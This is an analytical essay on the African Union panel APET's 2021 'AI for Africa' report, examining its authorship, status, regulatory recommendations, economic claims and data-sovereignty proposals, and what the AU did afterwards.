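# AI governance, ethics and regulation in the African Union panel's "AI for Africa" report

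## What is the AI for Africa report, and what authority does it have?

The African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET) is a group of senior scientists who advise African governments on new technology. APET's report *AI for Africa*, dated August 2021, covers what artificial intelligence (AI) could do for African economies and what governments would have to do to achieve this. Its ten chapters cover the technology; its uses in farming, medicine, mining, banking and schools; policy and regulation; investment; ethics and gender; research; skills; and recommendations. The report is advisory and binds no government. How much weight it deserves depends on who wrote it, who published it and what the African Union later did about AI.

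The African Union (AU) replaced the Organisation of African Unity in 2002 and includes all 55 African states. Heads of state and government take its most important decisions in the Assembly, ministers meet in the Executive Council, and the AU Commission in Addis Ababa serves as the secretariat. The African Union Development Agency (AUDA-NEPAD) is a separate body near Johannesburg that runs development programmes. It grew out of the New Partnership for Africa's Development (NEPAD), hosts the panel's secretariat and published the report. The separation between the agency and the Commission explains much of what happened to the panel's work after 2021.

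Both bodies work towards Agenda 2063, the AU's 50-year development plan, and the panel judges AI by its usefulness to that plan. The report's only table lists the plan's twenty goals alongside the matching United Nations Sustainable Development Goals and some uses of AI. For the goal of modern agriculture, APET gives the example of StarShea, a Ghanaian scheme whose mobile app connected women farmers to the global shea nut trade and, according to the panel, raised their earnings by more than half in six months.

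The panel uses "AI" to mean a broad field that includes machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data, and much of data science. It distinguishes specialised or "weak" AI, built for particular tasks, from "strong" AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do any intellectual task a human can. The panel expected AGI to take some time. The report's African examples are specialised systems, such as Nigerian software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays and models that predict which South African students are likely to fail a course.

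### The panel and its chair

APET began with a request from an AU technical committee on education, science and technology. AUDA-NEPAD's *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa* (2024) recounts that the committee wanted the Commission and the agency to guide member states on new technologies, including the regulation and ethics these would require. In December 2016 Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, then chairperson of the Commission, appointed ten experts. Their job is to provide analysis and policy recommendations at continental, regional and national level and to promote common approaches to regulation across Africa, but they have no power to make rules.

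The chair, Yaye Kène Gassama, described the panel's purpose in a 2018 presentation to a United Nations audience. She said that Africa had already gained from science in food production, malaria control, clean energy and information technology, and that the Commission and governments created APET to speed up this progress. The panel's first three choices were drones for precision farming, small local electricity grids, and gene drives, which spread a genetic trait through a wild population, in this case the mosquitoes that carry malaria. She argued that all three had reached a tipping point of relevance, maturity and urgency. AI was not yet among the panel's choices. She ended with a list of six things governments need in order to use such technologies, and included regulation alongside education and entrepreneurship, treating it as a means of adopting technology, as a development planner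 would.

Gassama came to AI with experience of writing rules for biotechnology, a contested technology. Her field is plant biotechnology and biosafety, which she teaches at Université Cheikh Anta Diop in Dakar. According to *Prof. Yaye Kene Gassama*, a short biography from the biotechnology organisation ISAAA AfriCenter, she was Senegal's minister for science and technology and in that role chaired the African ministerial council on the subject. She also coordinated Senegal's biosafety work for the United Nations Environment Programme and advised on laws for Senegal and West Africa that govern living modified organisms, the legal term for most genetically modified plants and animals.

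The report is inconsistent about Gassama's role. Its page of authors lists her as the only chair ("APET Chair"), but its contents page has an entry for "Co-chairs". The French edition, APET's *L'IA pour l'Afrique*, has the same mismatch. The contents page looks like a leftover from an earlier publication, since it also uses the agency's old name, NEPAD, for a page that uses AUDA-NEPAD. The second chair was likely Calestous Juma, the Kenyan scholar of innovation at Harvard. The report opens with a tribute to him, but the tribute gives no dates and does not call him co-chair. Juma died in December 2017, so if he shared the chair, he did so for about a year at most. By 2018 Gassama was listed as "Chair of APET". She was sole chair when the AI report came out, and she still held the post in February 2025.

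### Authors and legal status

The report's collective authors are the panel, its secretariat, and a group of African AI experts. The nine panel members list affiliations such as a Congolese medical research foundation and an Egyptian institute of agricultural genetic engineering, but no AI laboratory, so the experts probably supplied most of the technical content.

The report lists nineteen people on its research and drafting team, thirteen of them from outside AUDA-NEPAD. Thomas Meyer and Deshen Moodley work on AI at the University of Cape Town. Nelishia Pillay and Vukosi Marivate are computer scientists at the University of Pretoria, and Marivate is also listed under the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning network. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, also at Pretoria, is a philosopher who chaired the expert group behind UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Terence van Zyl comes from the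 University of Johannesburg, and Darlington Ahiale Akogo from the Ghanaian health company minoHealth AI Labs. These researchers have serious credentials, but they come from a narrow base for a report about a whole continent. Seven of the thirteen outside researchers held posts at South African universities, and only one gave a French-language institution as an affiliation.

The report belongs to a series of "APET Technology Reports", which AUDA-NEPAD issues to share "work in progress" and "preliminary research results". Under a disclaimer, the findings are the authors' alone and not necessarily shared by the agency or the member states. The report is neither a treaty nor a strategy adopted by the AU's Executive Council. A treaty such as the Malabo Convention, which covers cyber security and personal data, binds the states that ratify it. An adopted strategy creates no such legal duties but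 states an agreed AU position. Gassama could point to AU decisions of January 2018 for the panel's first three technologies, but the opening pages of the AI report cite no equivalent.

The report's wording is stronger than its status suggests. APET writes that African countries "must" develop AI policies over the next five years and uses "must" throughout, but the word is best read as "should, in the panel's view".

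### The dates and the state of the text

Both language editions are dated August 2021, but AUDA-NEPAD's *Pioneering Africa's AI Future*, a notice ahead of an expert meeting in August 2023, gives the release date as February 2023 and the title as *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Africa's Socio-Economic Development*. This is almost certainly the same document, because the report's suggested citation uses the "Harnessing" wording. Most likely, the panel completed the report in 2021 and the agency released it publicly about eighteen months later. The sensible publication year to use is 2021, as the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) does.

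Much of the text is older still. APET describes Cyril Ramaphosa as the AU's new chairperson, a post he held for a year from February 2020. It expects Russia to finish a national AI strategy by mid-June 2020, and it mentions a race to produce cheap ventilators for the coronavirus pandemic. The report therefore describes AI policy around the world roughly as it stood in early 2020. If the February 2023 release date is right, the report came out about three months after ChatGPT, though its text was written before ChatGPT existed.

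The text also did not get a proper final edit. In the English edition on AfricanLII, a free database of African law, the table of Agenda 2063 goals still contains an editor's comment, "The number order on this table does not make sense". The comment does not appear in the French edition. The same table repeats one sentence about discrimination, corruption and online government services for five different goals. A passage on research output lists five African countries with more than 1,500 AI publications each, then describes one "of those countries" as having 127. The report is also inconsistent about national strategies. The introduction includes Kenya and Tunisia among the countries releasing AI strategies or declarations, but according to chapter 5, no African country has a specific AI strategy. Any figure or factual claim in the report needs checking against another source before anyone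 relies on it.

The report's most serious defect is a missing section on policy and regulation. The contents page lists section 10.4, "Design policy and regulatory interventions for AI", in the chapter of recommendations, but the body of the English edition omits it. Section 10.4 there covers money for national AI initiatives, and the later sections are each numbered one lower than in the contents. The French edition has the same entry in its contents and the same omission, so this is not a fault of one digital copy. The panel clearly meant to include the section, since both the chapter's opening list and its conclusion include policy and regulation among the elements of a national strategy. A fragment may survive in the section on money, where a remark about supporting small firms is followed by "This balanced approach", which encourages innovation while protecting citizens, although nothing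 before it describes a balance. Anyone looking for the panel's advice on regulation has to rely mainly on chapter 5.

### The documents that followed

After 2021 the panel set out to write the AU's continental AI strategy itself. *A New Dawn* (2023), a blog post by APET's secretariat, describes consultations with AI experts from 2021 onwards. After meetings in Dakar and Kigali, AUDA-NEPAD called one in Addis Ababa in August 2023 to finalise the draft.

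Two documents came out of this work. The first is a white paper, a statement of policy options, which is dated June 2023 on its inside page and circulated in April 2024. The panel, its secretariat and a larger team of researchers wrote it, and Marivate and Akogo took part again. AUDA-NEPAD calls the text both a "White Paper" and a "Continental Strategy", and invites member states to carry out its recommendations. Its executive summary does not mention the 2021 report. The second document is a roadmap for 2024 to 2033, marked "Draft 1.0" and dated February 2024, with a section on the panel's position on AI and development. AUDA-NEPAD was less ambitious for this draft, giving it the subtitle "contributing towards a continental AU strategy on AI" and repeating the disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. The list of abbreviations still includes ACSA, which in the white paper stood for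 the African Union's AI "Continental Strategy for Africa", but now expands it as a "Continental Roadmap".

Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) supported both documents. IDRC's announcement of their launch, *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*, describes them as the start of a coordinated effort, with months of feedback from policymakers, funders, companies and academics still to come. No AU organ appears to have adopted either document.

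The AU Commission was meanwhile working on a separate AI strategy. In 2019 an AU committee responsible for communication and information technology, meeting in Sharm el-Sheikh, asked member states to form a working group on AI and to study a common African position. In November 2023 the same committee approved a conceptual framework, and the Executive Council endorsed it and told the Commission to produce a full strategy quickly. The Commission finished the text after online consultations in April 2024, with technical support from UNESCO, and the Executive Council adopted it as the Continental AI Strategy in Accra at its session of 18 and 19 July 2024. The strategy outranks everything the panel has written on AI, but it is not a treaty. In it the African Union calls on member states to develop their own AI strategies and governance, and the document gives the AU no means of compelling them.

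The panel's report was one of several inputs to the Continental AI Strategy, which gives it a paragraph in a survey of earlier regional efforts, alongside a 2018 study by the African Development Bank, a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and a blueprint by the Smart Africa alliance. The footnote cites a news item about a meeting in Rwanda, not the report itself. AUDA-NEPAD staff contributed to the strategy, including Lukovi Seke, who had served on the report's drafting team.

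Another roadmap, covering 2025 to 2030, followed in February 2025. AUDA-NEPAD developed it under the panel's guidance and accepts that the Continental AI Strategy now takes precedence, describing the roadmap as a "complementary resource" to it. The roadmap is meant to turn policy into steps with dates: regulatory structures and pilot projects by 2027, and wider use across the main economic sectors by 2030. Its executive summary names no adopting body and does not mention the 2021 report. The front matter still reflects an older ambition by calling the roadmap "This Continental Strategy".

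## What strategies and rules does the report ask for, and how does it balance risk against innovation?

In chapter 5, APET says that frameworks such as Agenda 2063 influence a country's strategy, which informs its policy, which in turn drives regulation. A government should therefore know what it wants from AI before it writes rules for it. This order affects how the panel handles risk, because regulation starts from the country's development goals rather than from a list of harms.

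### A federated strategy

The panel proposes what it calls a federated strategy, in which the AU handles whatever is common to all of Africa and each country handles what is specific to it. It justifies this by the continent's diversity. It wants strategy to grow from the bottom up and warns governments against "copy-and-paste" policies from the North. It never lists which matters belong at which level, though its recommendations give some idea. The AU would get a regulatory framework for medical AI, a fund for start-ups and an institute, while countries would write the strategies and find most of the money. AUDA-NEPAD would monitor progress and keep member states moving towards a common goal, but the panel suggests no powers for doing so.

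Regional blocs have no clear place in this two-level scheme, and they have since begun work on their own strategies. Sean Whitehead of the news site iAfrica reported in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (2026) that a draft strategy for the East African Community had reached ministers by November. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa began consultations on a strategy in August 2026, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Is gender surviving Africa’s AI policy boom?*. Kenya belongs to both blocs, so it could end up with one national strategy, two regional ones and a continental one.

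Chapter 10 lists the parts of a national strategy: infrastructure; awareness, education and research; shared development tools and standards; policy and regulation (whose section is missing); funding; and ties to an African institute. Infrastructure includes organisations as well as machines, and APET suggests a national AI institute modelled on South Africa's Centre for AI Research. The panel also recommends that each strategy have indicators, so that a government can track progress and check repeatedly whether its policies work, but it doesn't propose any. It does set some targets, such as 400 new African PhDs in AI and related fields within five years and an AI centre of excellence in every country by 2030. Because these targets count people and buildings, meeting them all would not show a government whether AI had improved a clinic or harmed its patients.

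The African Institute for AI would link the national institutes, connect universities, keep a store of tools, advise governments on regulation, and write guidelines for AI development in Africa. There is no sign that the AU had set it up by late 2026. The African Union's *Draft Continental AI Strategy* (2024) lists an African Research Centre of AI among its abbreviations, but a research centre would not do the coordinating work the panel intended. Future Media News (2025) reported that the AU was helping member states through AUDA-NEPAD and its specialised institutions, so existing bodies have taken on some of that work. National institutions have moved faster. In June 2026, Rwanda approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency, its first institution devoted entirely to AI (Whitehead, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, 2026).

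### Thirty countries in five years

The panel's most testable target is for at least 30 African countries to have AI-specific policies within five years. The five years, counted from the report's date, ended in August 2026.

APET was wrong about how many African countries already had national AI strategies. The report's introduction names two countries, chapter 5 says there were none, and the executive summary says only Kenya had a task force working towards a strategy. These statements partly cover different things, since a task force is not a strategy, but "none" was wrong even in early 2020. Mauritius published Africa's first national AI strategy in 2018, as Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u note in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). The panel had reason to check Mauritius, because it cites an index that placed the country among the five African governments best prepared for AI.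 Egypt published its strategy in 2020, perhaps too late for the drafters but well before the report's cover date of August 2021. Two countries therefore had strategies by that date, but the introduction names two others.

The best recent count of African countries with AI strategies comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Its *AI governance in Africa*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi with officials and experts from 12 African countries, lists 17 countries with adopted strategies as of April 2026. But it lists Lesotho both as an adopter and as a country still drafting, and it omits Namibia, although *Understanding Africa's AI governance landscape*, in the Gambian newspaper The Point, reported that Namibia published a strategy in early 2025.

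| Status | Countries |
|---|---|
| Adopted strategy, OECD count, April 2026 | Algeria, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya, Mauritania, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Tunisia, Zambia, Zimbabwe |
| Strategy reported by The Point only | Namibia |
| Strategy or policy in preparation at last report | Gabon, South Africa, Tanzania, Togo, Uganda |
| AI law in draft | Ethiopia, Kenya, Morocco |

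Africa missed the target by a wide margin. The total is only 24 even with Namibia, all five unfinished strategies and Morocco's draft law included. In late November 2026, Gabon was still finalising its draft after government officials and development partners had reviewed it (Whitehead, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*, 2026). South African officials were also still rewriting theirs, and told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it (Whitehead, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, 2026).

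Counting from February 2023, when AUDA-NEPAD says the panel released the report, gives a later deadline of February 2028, but Africa would probably still miss it. Thirteen of the 17 countries adopted their first strategy between 2023 and April 2026, or about four a year. At that pace, Africa would reach 30 countries with strategies in 2029.

Binding law is much rarer. allAfrica reported that by June 2026 Kenya and Ethiopia had tabled draft AI laws and Morocco was drafting one. South African members of parliament were considering a dedicated act. The initiatives the OECD highlights include a governance framework in Egypt and ethics guidelines in Rwanda, but the only statutes among them are data protection laws. Probably no African country had a comprehensive AI law in force when the panel's five years ended.

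### Soft rules first

APET wants three kinds of regulation: rules for AI itself, rules for industries that use it, such as self-driving vehicles, and self-regulation through standards and codes of practice. Until formal systems are ready, it says African countries should rely on soft regulation, meaning guidelines and principles without legal penalties.

Starting with guidelines makes good practical sense because a ministry can write them quickly and change them easily, and the panel suspects that a shortage of skills explains why so few countries had AI laws. But companies can ignore guidelines without penalty. The panel also sets no date or condition for moving on to binding rules, so the temporary guidelines could easily become permanent.

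Several governments have chosen non-binding rules. Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles in November 2026, as Whitehead reported in *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter* (2026). Kenya's approach looks stronger because its data protection regulator has drafted non-binding guidance on how AI systems can comply with a binding law, the Data Protection Act of 2019. The digital rights organisation CIPESA welcomed the draft but objected that citing only national laws and leaving out continental agreements risks inconsistency, which a federated strategy is supposed to prevent.

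The panel makes exceptions for politics, warfare and healthcare, where it thinks AI could do enough harm that each needs its own rules. On warfare, it mainly asks for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons". For healthcare, it proposes an AU framework that would adopt and extend two international efforts: a focus group on health AI run by the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization, and a forum of medical device regulators. This is sensible because small regulators would not each have to invent the same tests, and companies would face fewer conflicting demands. But much of the benefit depends on whether one country's approval of a product would count in another, which the panel does not address.

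APET asks for separate rules for only three sectors, which leaves out some of the dangers it describes. In chapter 7, it warns that biased algorithms could deny people home loans because of their race, age or gender, and it discusses courts that use predictions to decide on bail. In chapter 2, it counts public safety among the most controversial uses of AI and acknowledges that predictive policing could target innocent people. But it asks for no separate rules for banks, courts or the police. On policing, it relies mainly on prediction tools being deployed well, and argues that they could reduce human bias.

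### Testing AI on every group

The most specific proposal in the regulatory chapter is precision evaluation, in which regulators and manufacturers would measure an AI system's performance separately for every demographic group it is meant to serve and for every combination of those groups.

Suppose software for reading chest X-rays is right for 95% of patients in a group that makes up 80% of the population, and for 70% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. A regulator who sees only the overall figure may approve the software, although it is wrong for three in ten patients in the smaller group.

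Combinations of categories matter because single categories can also hide a gap. Suppose an AI system is 95% accurate for urban women and rural men but 75% accurate for rural women and urban men. If the four groups are equal in size, average accuracy is 85% for women, for men, for urban people and for rural people. Separate tests by sex and by place would show no gap.

Testing every combination of sex, age and ethnicity is difficult because it takes so many cases. Two sexes, four age bands and ten ethnic groups make 80 combinations, so testing 100 cases for each would require 8,000 labelled scans. Even then, a measured accuracy of 70% for one combination would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Many African health systems lack that much data, and APET says reliable health data is "not readily available in Africa". A regulator would have to choose which combinations to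 test, how many cases to require and how large a gap in accuracy to tolerate, but the panel gives no guidance on these choices.

The report credits the method to a 2020 paper by Darlington Akogo, who was on the report's drafting team and comes from a company that makes health AI, so its endorsement is not independent. The reasoning is still sound, and the method would mean more work for companies like his. It could also help with systems built abroad. The OECD observes that African governments have few ways to govern these systems, but one is to attach conditions to market access, and results for local groups would make a good condition.

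### Deepfakes and fake news

The panel prefers soft rules, but on political speech it calls for "highly restrictive" regulation of fake news and deepfakes (AI-made recordings of people saying or doing things they never did). It also recommends tools to detect both.

A faked recording of a candidate, released the night before an election, can change votes before anyone disproves it, and a voluntary code will not stop a campaign that intends to cheat. The panel also fears that fabricated videos will be presented as evidence in court. Both risks are good reasons for some binding rule.

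They do not justify treating fake news in the same way. Experts can usually examine whether a recording is genuine, but the government and its critics often disagree about whether a news report is false, and a broad law lets the government's prosecutors bring the case. The 2019 Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa tells states to repeal laws that make publishing false news a crime. It accepts limits on expression only if the law sets them out, they serve a legitimate aim, and they are necessary and proportionate. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the AU body that oversees the continent's main human rights treaty, adopted the declaration about two years before the date on the report, but the panel's regulatory advice does not mention it.

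One example of the danger is Tunisia's Decree-Law 54 of 2022, which sets prison terms for spreading false news online. In July 2024 a court used it to convict the lawyer Sonia Dahmani over sarcastic remarks she made about the country on television, though the case involved no deepfake.

A narrower rule could address the panel's concern and probably also meet the commission's test. It would forbid passing off a fabricated recording of a real person as genuine to deceive voters or a court. It would exempt satire and rely on corrections and damages before resorting to prison sentences.

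### The economic case

The panel's enthusiasm for AI rests partly on economic forecasts, and the most prominent one is wrong. APET cites a study by the accounting firm PwC for the claim that AI could raise world GDP by 14%, or $115.7 trillion, by 2030. The figure appears twice. PwC's 2017 forecast was $15.7 trillion, as *Empowering Africa* (2024) reports, so the panel almost certainly added a digit. If $115.7 trillion were 14% of world GDP, the total would be about $826 trillion, but it was under $100 trillion at the time. Using $15.7 trillion gives a plausible total of $112 trillion.

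The panel also cites a gain of $1.2 trillion, or 5.6% of GDP, but that figure covers Africa, Oceania and some Asian markets together, so Africa's share is unclear.

The executive summary opens with the bolder claim that AI could double the growth rate of African economies by 2035, but gives no source. The claim resembles a 2016 forecast by the consultancy Accenture that covered twelve developed economies, none of them in Africa.

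A newer estimate for Africa is lower. The African Development Bank put the possible gain at up to $1 trillion in extra GDP by 2035, nearly a third of the continent's current output, according to the news site IT-Online. By comparison, if a $3 trillion economy doubled its growth from 4% to 8% a year, it would reach about $6.5 trillion after ten years instead of $4.4 trillion. That difference of about $2 trillion is twice the bank's upper figure. The bank's estimate also assumes that AI spreads widely and fairly. AI may still be well worth pursuing, but the panel's numbers are not a sound basis for deciding how much risk to accept for it.

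### Risk against innovation

APET wants regulations that prevent the abuse of AI and still allow innovation. It refers readers to section 8.2 for details, but that section is about AI research.

Chapter 4 of "AI for Africa" comes closest to a method for balancing risk against innovation. It adapts a scheme for assessing new technology, in which a government would ask whether an AI project meets a development need, whether the effect would be large, whether the country has the resources, and whether it can manage the risks. These questions are a reasonable way to choose projects, but they don't define how much risk a regulator should accept or what a company must prove before it sells a product.

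The panel's best example of regulation making innovation possible is Rwanda, which amended its aviation rules so that drones could carry blood and medicine to remote areas. The panel praises the government's agility but leaves out the safety conditions that came with the change, which another country would need to know to copy it.

Risk tiers would fill much of the gap. In the approach the OECD describes, obligations rise with the harm a system could do. Uses in healthcare, justice and biometric identification face strict oversight, low-risk uses face little, and regulators must state openly what level of risk they accept. The panel's three special sectors are a rough substitute, because sorting by sector puts a hospital's appointment software under strict rules and leaves out a bank's loan-scoring algorithm, which can do far more damage. The OECD also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in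 which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The panel does not propose any, and Senegal's sandbox was not yet running when the OECD wrote.

The OECD calls the trade-off between regulation and innovation a false dichotomy, because predictable rules reduce uncertainty for companies and build public trust. The panel partly agrees. In chapter 6 it treats distrust as an obstacle to adoption that better privacy and security rules would help remove. But the argument has limits, because testing 80 combinations of patients costs money, which burdens a small start-up more than a large foreign firm.

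The African Union's Continental AI Strategy starts from existing law. *What AU's New Continental AI Strategy Means for African Businesses* (Hecks, 2025) lists its governance activities, which include applying and amending current laws and finding the gaps in them. This approach is more practical than the panel's list, since most countries already have data protection, consumer and cyber security laws, and regulators to apply at least some of them. The AU also recommends impact assessments that can identify harms, as APC notes, and calls for an African charter on trustworthy AI. The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030, and minimising risk is one of its five aims.

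Enforcement is the weak point of both documents. APET tells countries to work out which institutions will secure compliance and what they will cost, but proposes no regulator. The AU leaves enforcement to its members. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* reported that several African governments have strategies or draft rules but struggle to set up the institutions and find the staff to carry them out. According to the index, the cause is differences in administrative, technical and financial capacity, not a lack of political ambition.

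## What does the report recommend on data protection and data sovereignty?

AI systems learn from data, so whoever controls the data largely decides what gets built and who profits. The report has no chapter on data protection and sovereignty, but makes recommendations on them in the executive summary and five chapters. These recommendations are in tension because APET wants governments to protect people's information and also to publish and share far more data.

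### Protecting personal data

The panel starts from the Malabo Convention, the AU's 2014 treaty, and suggests that together with Agenda 2063 it could give African countries a "shared vision" for their AI policies. The convention is a good base because each country that ratifies it must pass a data protection law and set up an independent authority. People gain the right to see the data an organisation holds about them, to correct it and to object to its use. The convention also forbids decisions with serious effects on a person that are based solely on automated profiling, which would cover many loan-scoring systems. Oddly, the panel never asks governments to ratify the convention, even though in August 2021 it still lacked the 15 ratifications it needed to take effect.

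The panel's other legal reference is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. APET tells African countries to take account of it when they revise their laws, and says it provides "complete protection of personal data", although no law can do that. African countries have practical reasons to follow the GDPR closely, because it applies to African companies that sell to people in the EU, and because personal data can leave the EU most easily for countries whose protection the European Commission judges adequate. The panel does not explain how its advice fits with its warning against copy-and-paste policies from the North. Enforcing the GDPR also requires regulators with money and staff, so a country that copies only the text may end up with an unenforced law.

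For everyday practice, the panel proposes an "agnostic" data governance framework, presumably meaning one not tied to any sector or technology. It would cover data storage, integrity, privacy and security, and each government agency, business and university would adapt it. A ready-made template would help a small ministry, but the proposal is weak because it sets no minimum requirements. Unless the framework marks some privacy rules as fixed, a company could remove them when adapting it.

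APET also wants laws that give citizens a right to an explanation when governments intrude on their privacy, and a say when governments use AI to make decisions about them. The proposal is aimed at the state, although the same chapter describes banks that avoid complex AI models because they are hard to explain. A farmer whose bank refuses her a loan needs an explanation as much as a citizen under surveillance does. She needs one she can act on, such as that two missed repayments counted against her, rather than a list of the model's millions of internal numbers. The panel does not say how much detail the right would guarantee.

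In chapter 7, APET discusses who owns personal data, which it predicts may become one of the most valuable commodities of the future. It concludes that Africa needs privacy laws and a public that understands the basics of AI, but it does not settle who owns the data.

FarmDrive, one of the panel's own examples, is an app in which small farmers record their income and expenses, and lenders use the records to decide whether to give them credit. A privacy law would let a farmer see and correct her records, and a right to data portability like the GDPR's would also let her take them to a competing lender. Ownership would let her sell the records outright, but she would be in a poor position to bargain if she needed cash before planting season. Rights that she cannot sign away would probably protect her better. APET does call for portability, but uses the word to mean that applications should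 work smoothly with data from different countries.

### Open data and indigenous datasets

The panel is more specific about data sharing. It wants every AU member to start an open data initiative like Ghana's, which publishes government data for anyone to use, so that African developers can train their systems on it. The AU would then combine the national collections into a continental one. This requires a common standard, because a table of monthly rainfall by district cannot be directly combined with one of weekly rainfall by weather station. APET does not say how well Ghana's initiative has worked or who would pay for the continental version.

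In chapter 8, the panel calls for "indigenous datasets" that Africans collect, store securely and use for Africa's benefit. It also warns that a continent that does not create and host its own web services faces a national security risk. This is the idea of data sovereignty, though the report never uses that term.

The two sets of recommendations conflict, and the panel does not seem to notice. Open data is available to everyone, so a company in California can download Ghana's crop statistics as easily as a start-up in Kumasi can. The California company has far more computing power and staff to turn them into a product, which it may then sell back to Ghana. Data protection law does not prevent this, because it covers information about identifiable people, not data such as soil maps. APET does not say how the benefit would stay in Africa.

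One possible answer is a licence with different terms for different users. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which lawyers at the University of Pretoria helped to draft after the panel's report came out, sets easier terms for users in developing countries and asks those in rich countries to share the benefits. Such a licence is hard to enforce because it is hard to tell whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. In the panel's later white paper, AUDA-NEPAD recommends national data strategies that cover the commercialisation of data, along with data marketplaces and measures to create demand for local data centres. Selling data brings in some money, but a large foreign company can usually outbid a local one.

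Open data can also threaten privacy. The panel lists this among the legal issues that AI raises but offers no remedy. Deleting names is often not enough, because a village, a date of birth and a rare diagnosis may together identify one person. Combining national data collections makes it easier to identify people this way.

### The digital colonisation argument

The strongest warning about foreign control comes from Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese AI expert who contributed to the panel's white paper and served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. In UN News' *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa*, he calls colonisation the biggest threat AI poses to the continent. He argues that multinational companies could impose their products across Africa and leave no room for local ones, because they already own most of the data generated there, their infrastructure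 is elsewhere, and most African AI experts work abroad. He also fears that weak regulation will make Africa a testing ground for technologies that nobody there has approved.

Ndiaye gave UN News no figures, and "control" would be more accurate than "own", since few legal systems treat personal data as property. But the African Union shares the worry. Its Continental AI Strategy states that a handful of companies now have access to most data on the African population.

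One argument for openness is that if the largest companies already have their own data, closing public collections will hardly slow them down, while a start-up in Kampala or Dakar may have no other source. Many African countries are too small to gather enough cases of a rare disease, or enough recordings of a minority language, on their own. Pooled data would also make precision evaluation easier for regulators.

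In an interview with Ula Rutkowska of Apolitical, a network for public officials, Ndiaye argued that no single country can stand up to the big technology companies, and that African countries should build shared infrastructure and exchange data with each other. He wants a continental legal framework to keep data collected in Africa on the continent, and said sovereignty also means using that data to build African products. His position is more coherent than the panel's because it lets African countries share data while restricting its transfer off the continent.

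It would also be expensive. According to figures the African Union cites, Africa had 15% of the world's people in 2023 but only about 97 of its 5,364 large data centres (1.8%), and these met only about a tenth of the continent's demand. Storing data in Africa also doesn't guarantee African control over it. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law, American authorities can order American companies to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. That includes data Microsoft controls at its South African data centre, which APET mentions as a sign of progress.

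### Two hospitals and one model

Federated learning seems to avoid the conflict, since it lets several organisations train one model without exchanging their records. APET mentions it in a single sentence, as a way to develop AI without compromising users' security and confidentiality.

Suppose a hospital in Accra has 6,000 chest X-rays and one in Lusaka has 2,000, and they want to train a shared model that detects tuberculosis. The simplest method is to pool the records by copying all 8,000 scans to one server. Pooling is good for the model's quality because one team can look at every image, find mislabelled scans and check the results for small groups of patients. But it does little for patients' privacy, since a single break-in exposes everyone, and once Lusaka has sent its copies to Accra, it can no longer control what happens to them.

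National data sovereignty rules can also block the continental sharing that the panel wants. The Malabo Convention restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the AU but not between members, so it would not stop Lusaka from sending the scans. Zambia's Data Protection Act, as passed in 2021, is stricter and requires sensitive personal data to stay on servers in Zambia. The hospitals could still pool their records in Lusaka, but if Ghana had the same rule, they could not pool them at all.

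With federated learning, the scans stay in their own hospitals. A central server sends both hospitals the same starting model. Each trains it on its own scans and returns only the model's adjusted numbers, called parameters. The server averages them, giving Accra three times the weight because it has three times as many scans, and sends the result back for another round. If Accra's training moves one parameter to 0.40 and Lusaka's moves it to 0.80, the new value is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.50.

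This prevents a thief from stealing the whole collection at one site, and each hospital keeps custody of its records. But the parameters can still reveal information about patients. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training images from the updates that participants in this kind of training share. Encryption can hide each hospital's contribution from the server, but it does not help much when there are only two hospitals. Accra knows its own value and the average, so it can work out that Lusaka's was (0.50 − 0.75 × 0.40) ÷ 0.25 = 0.80. Adding random noise to the updates reduces the leak but makes the model less accurate. Keeping the collections separate also makes mislabelled scans harder to find, because nobody sees both.

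Federated learning also does not determine who owns the finished model. If a foreign company runs the server and keeps the rights, the profit goes abroad even though the X-rays stay in Africa. Whichever method they choose, the hospitals would need a contract that gives them a share of the model, or at least free use of it.

### Laws and regulators since 2021

The AU adopted the Malabo Convention in 2014, but it took effect only on 8 June 2023, after Mauritania became the fifteenth country to ratify it. Those fifteen countries were just over a quarter of the AU's members and did not include Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya or Egypt. Without these four, the continent's largest digital markets, the treaty is a weak basis for a shared vision, although all four have their own data protection laws.

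The AU's 2022 Data Policy Framework goes further than the panel on data, but it is non-binding guidance. The framework, whose principles include sovereignty, is meant to help countries build data systems that protect privacy and support business and innovation. In its Continental AI Strategy, the African Union builds on the framework by asking countries to pass personal data protection laws and make non-personal data easier to share. It also recommends regional data pools, data markets and more data exchange across African borders, and tells governments to decide which data must stay in the country.

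Distinguishing personal from non-personal data removes part of the panel's conflict between protecting data and sharing it, because a country can protect medical records and still publish rainfall figures. The distinction does not settle who profits from those figures. The AU is unclear on sovereignty itself. A sentence in its strategy attributes the difficulty of using foreign computers to "the lack of adequate bandwidth and data sovereignty regulations", which could mean either that such regulations are missing or that they are an obstacle.

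The African Union's strategy cites 2019 research that found national open data portals in 25 countries. It calls this a third of the continent, but 25 countries is nearly half. The strategy also acknowledges that the quality of the published data varies and that most public and private data remains inaccessible.

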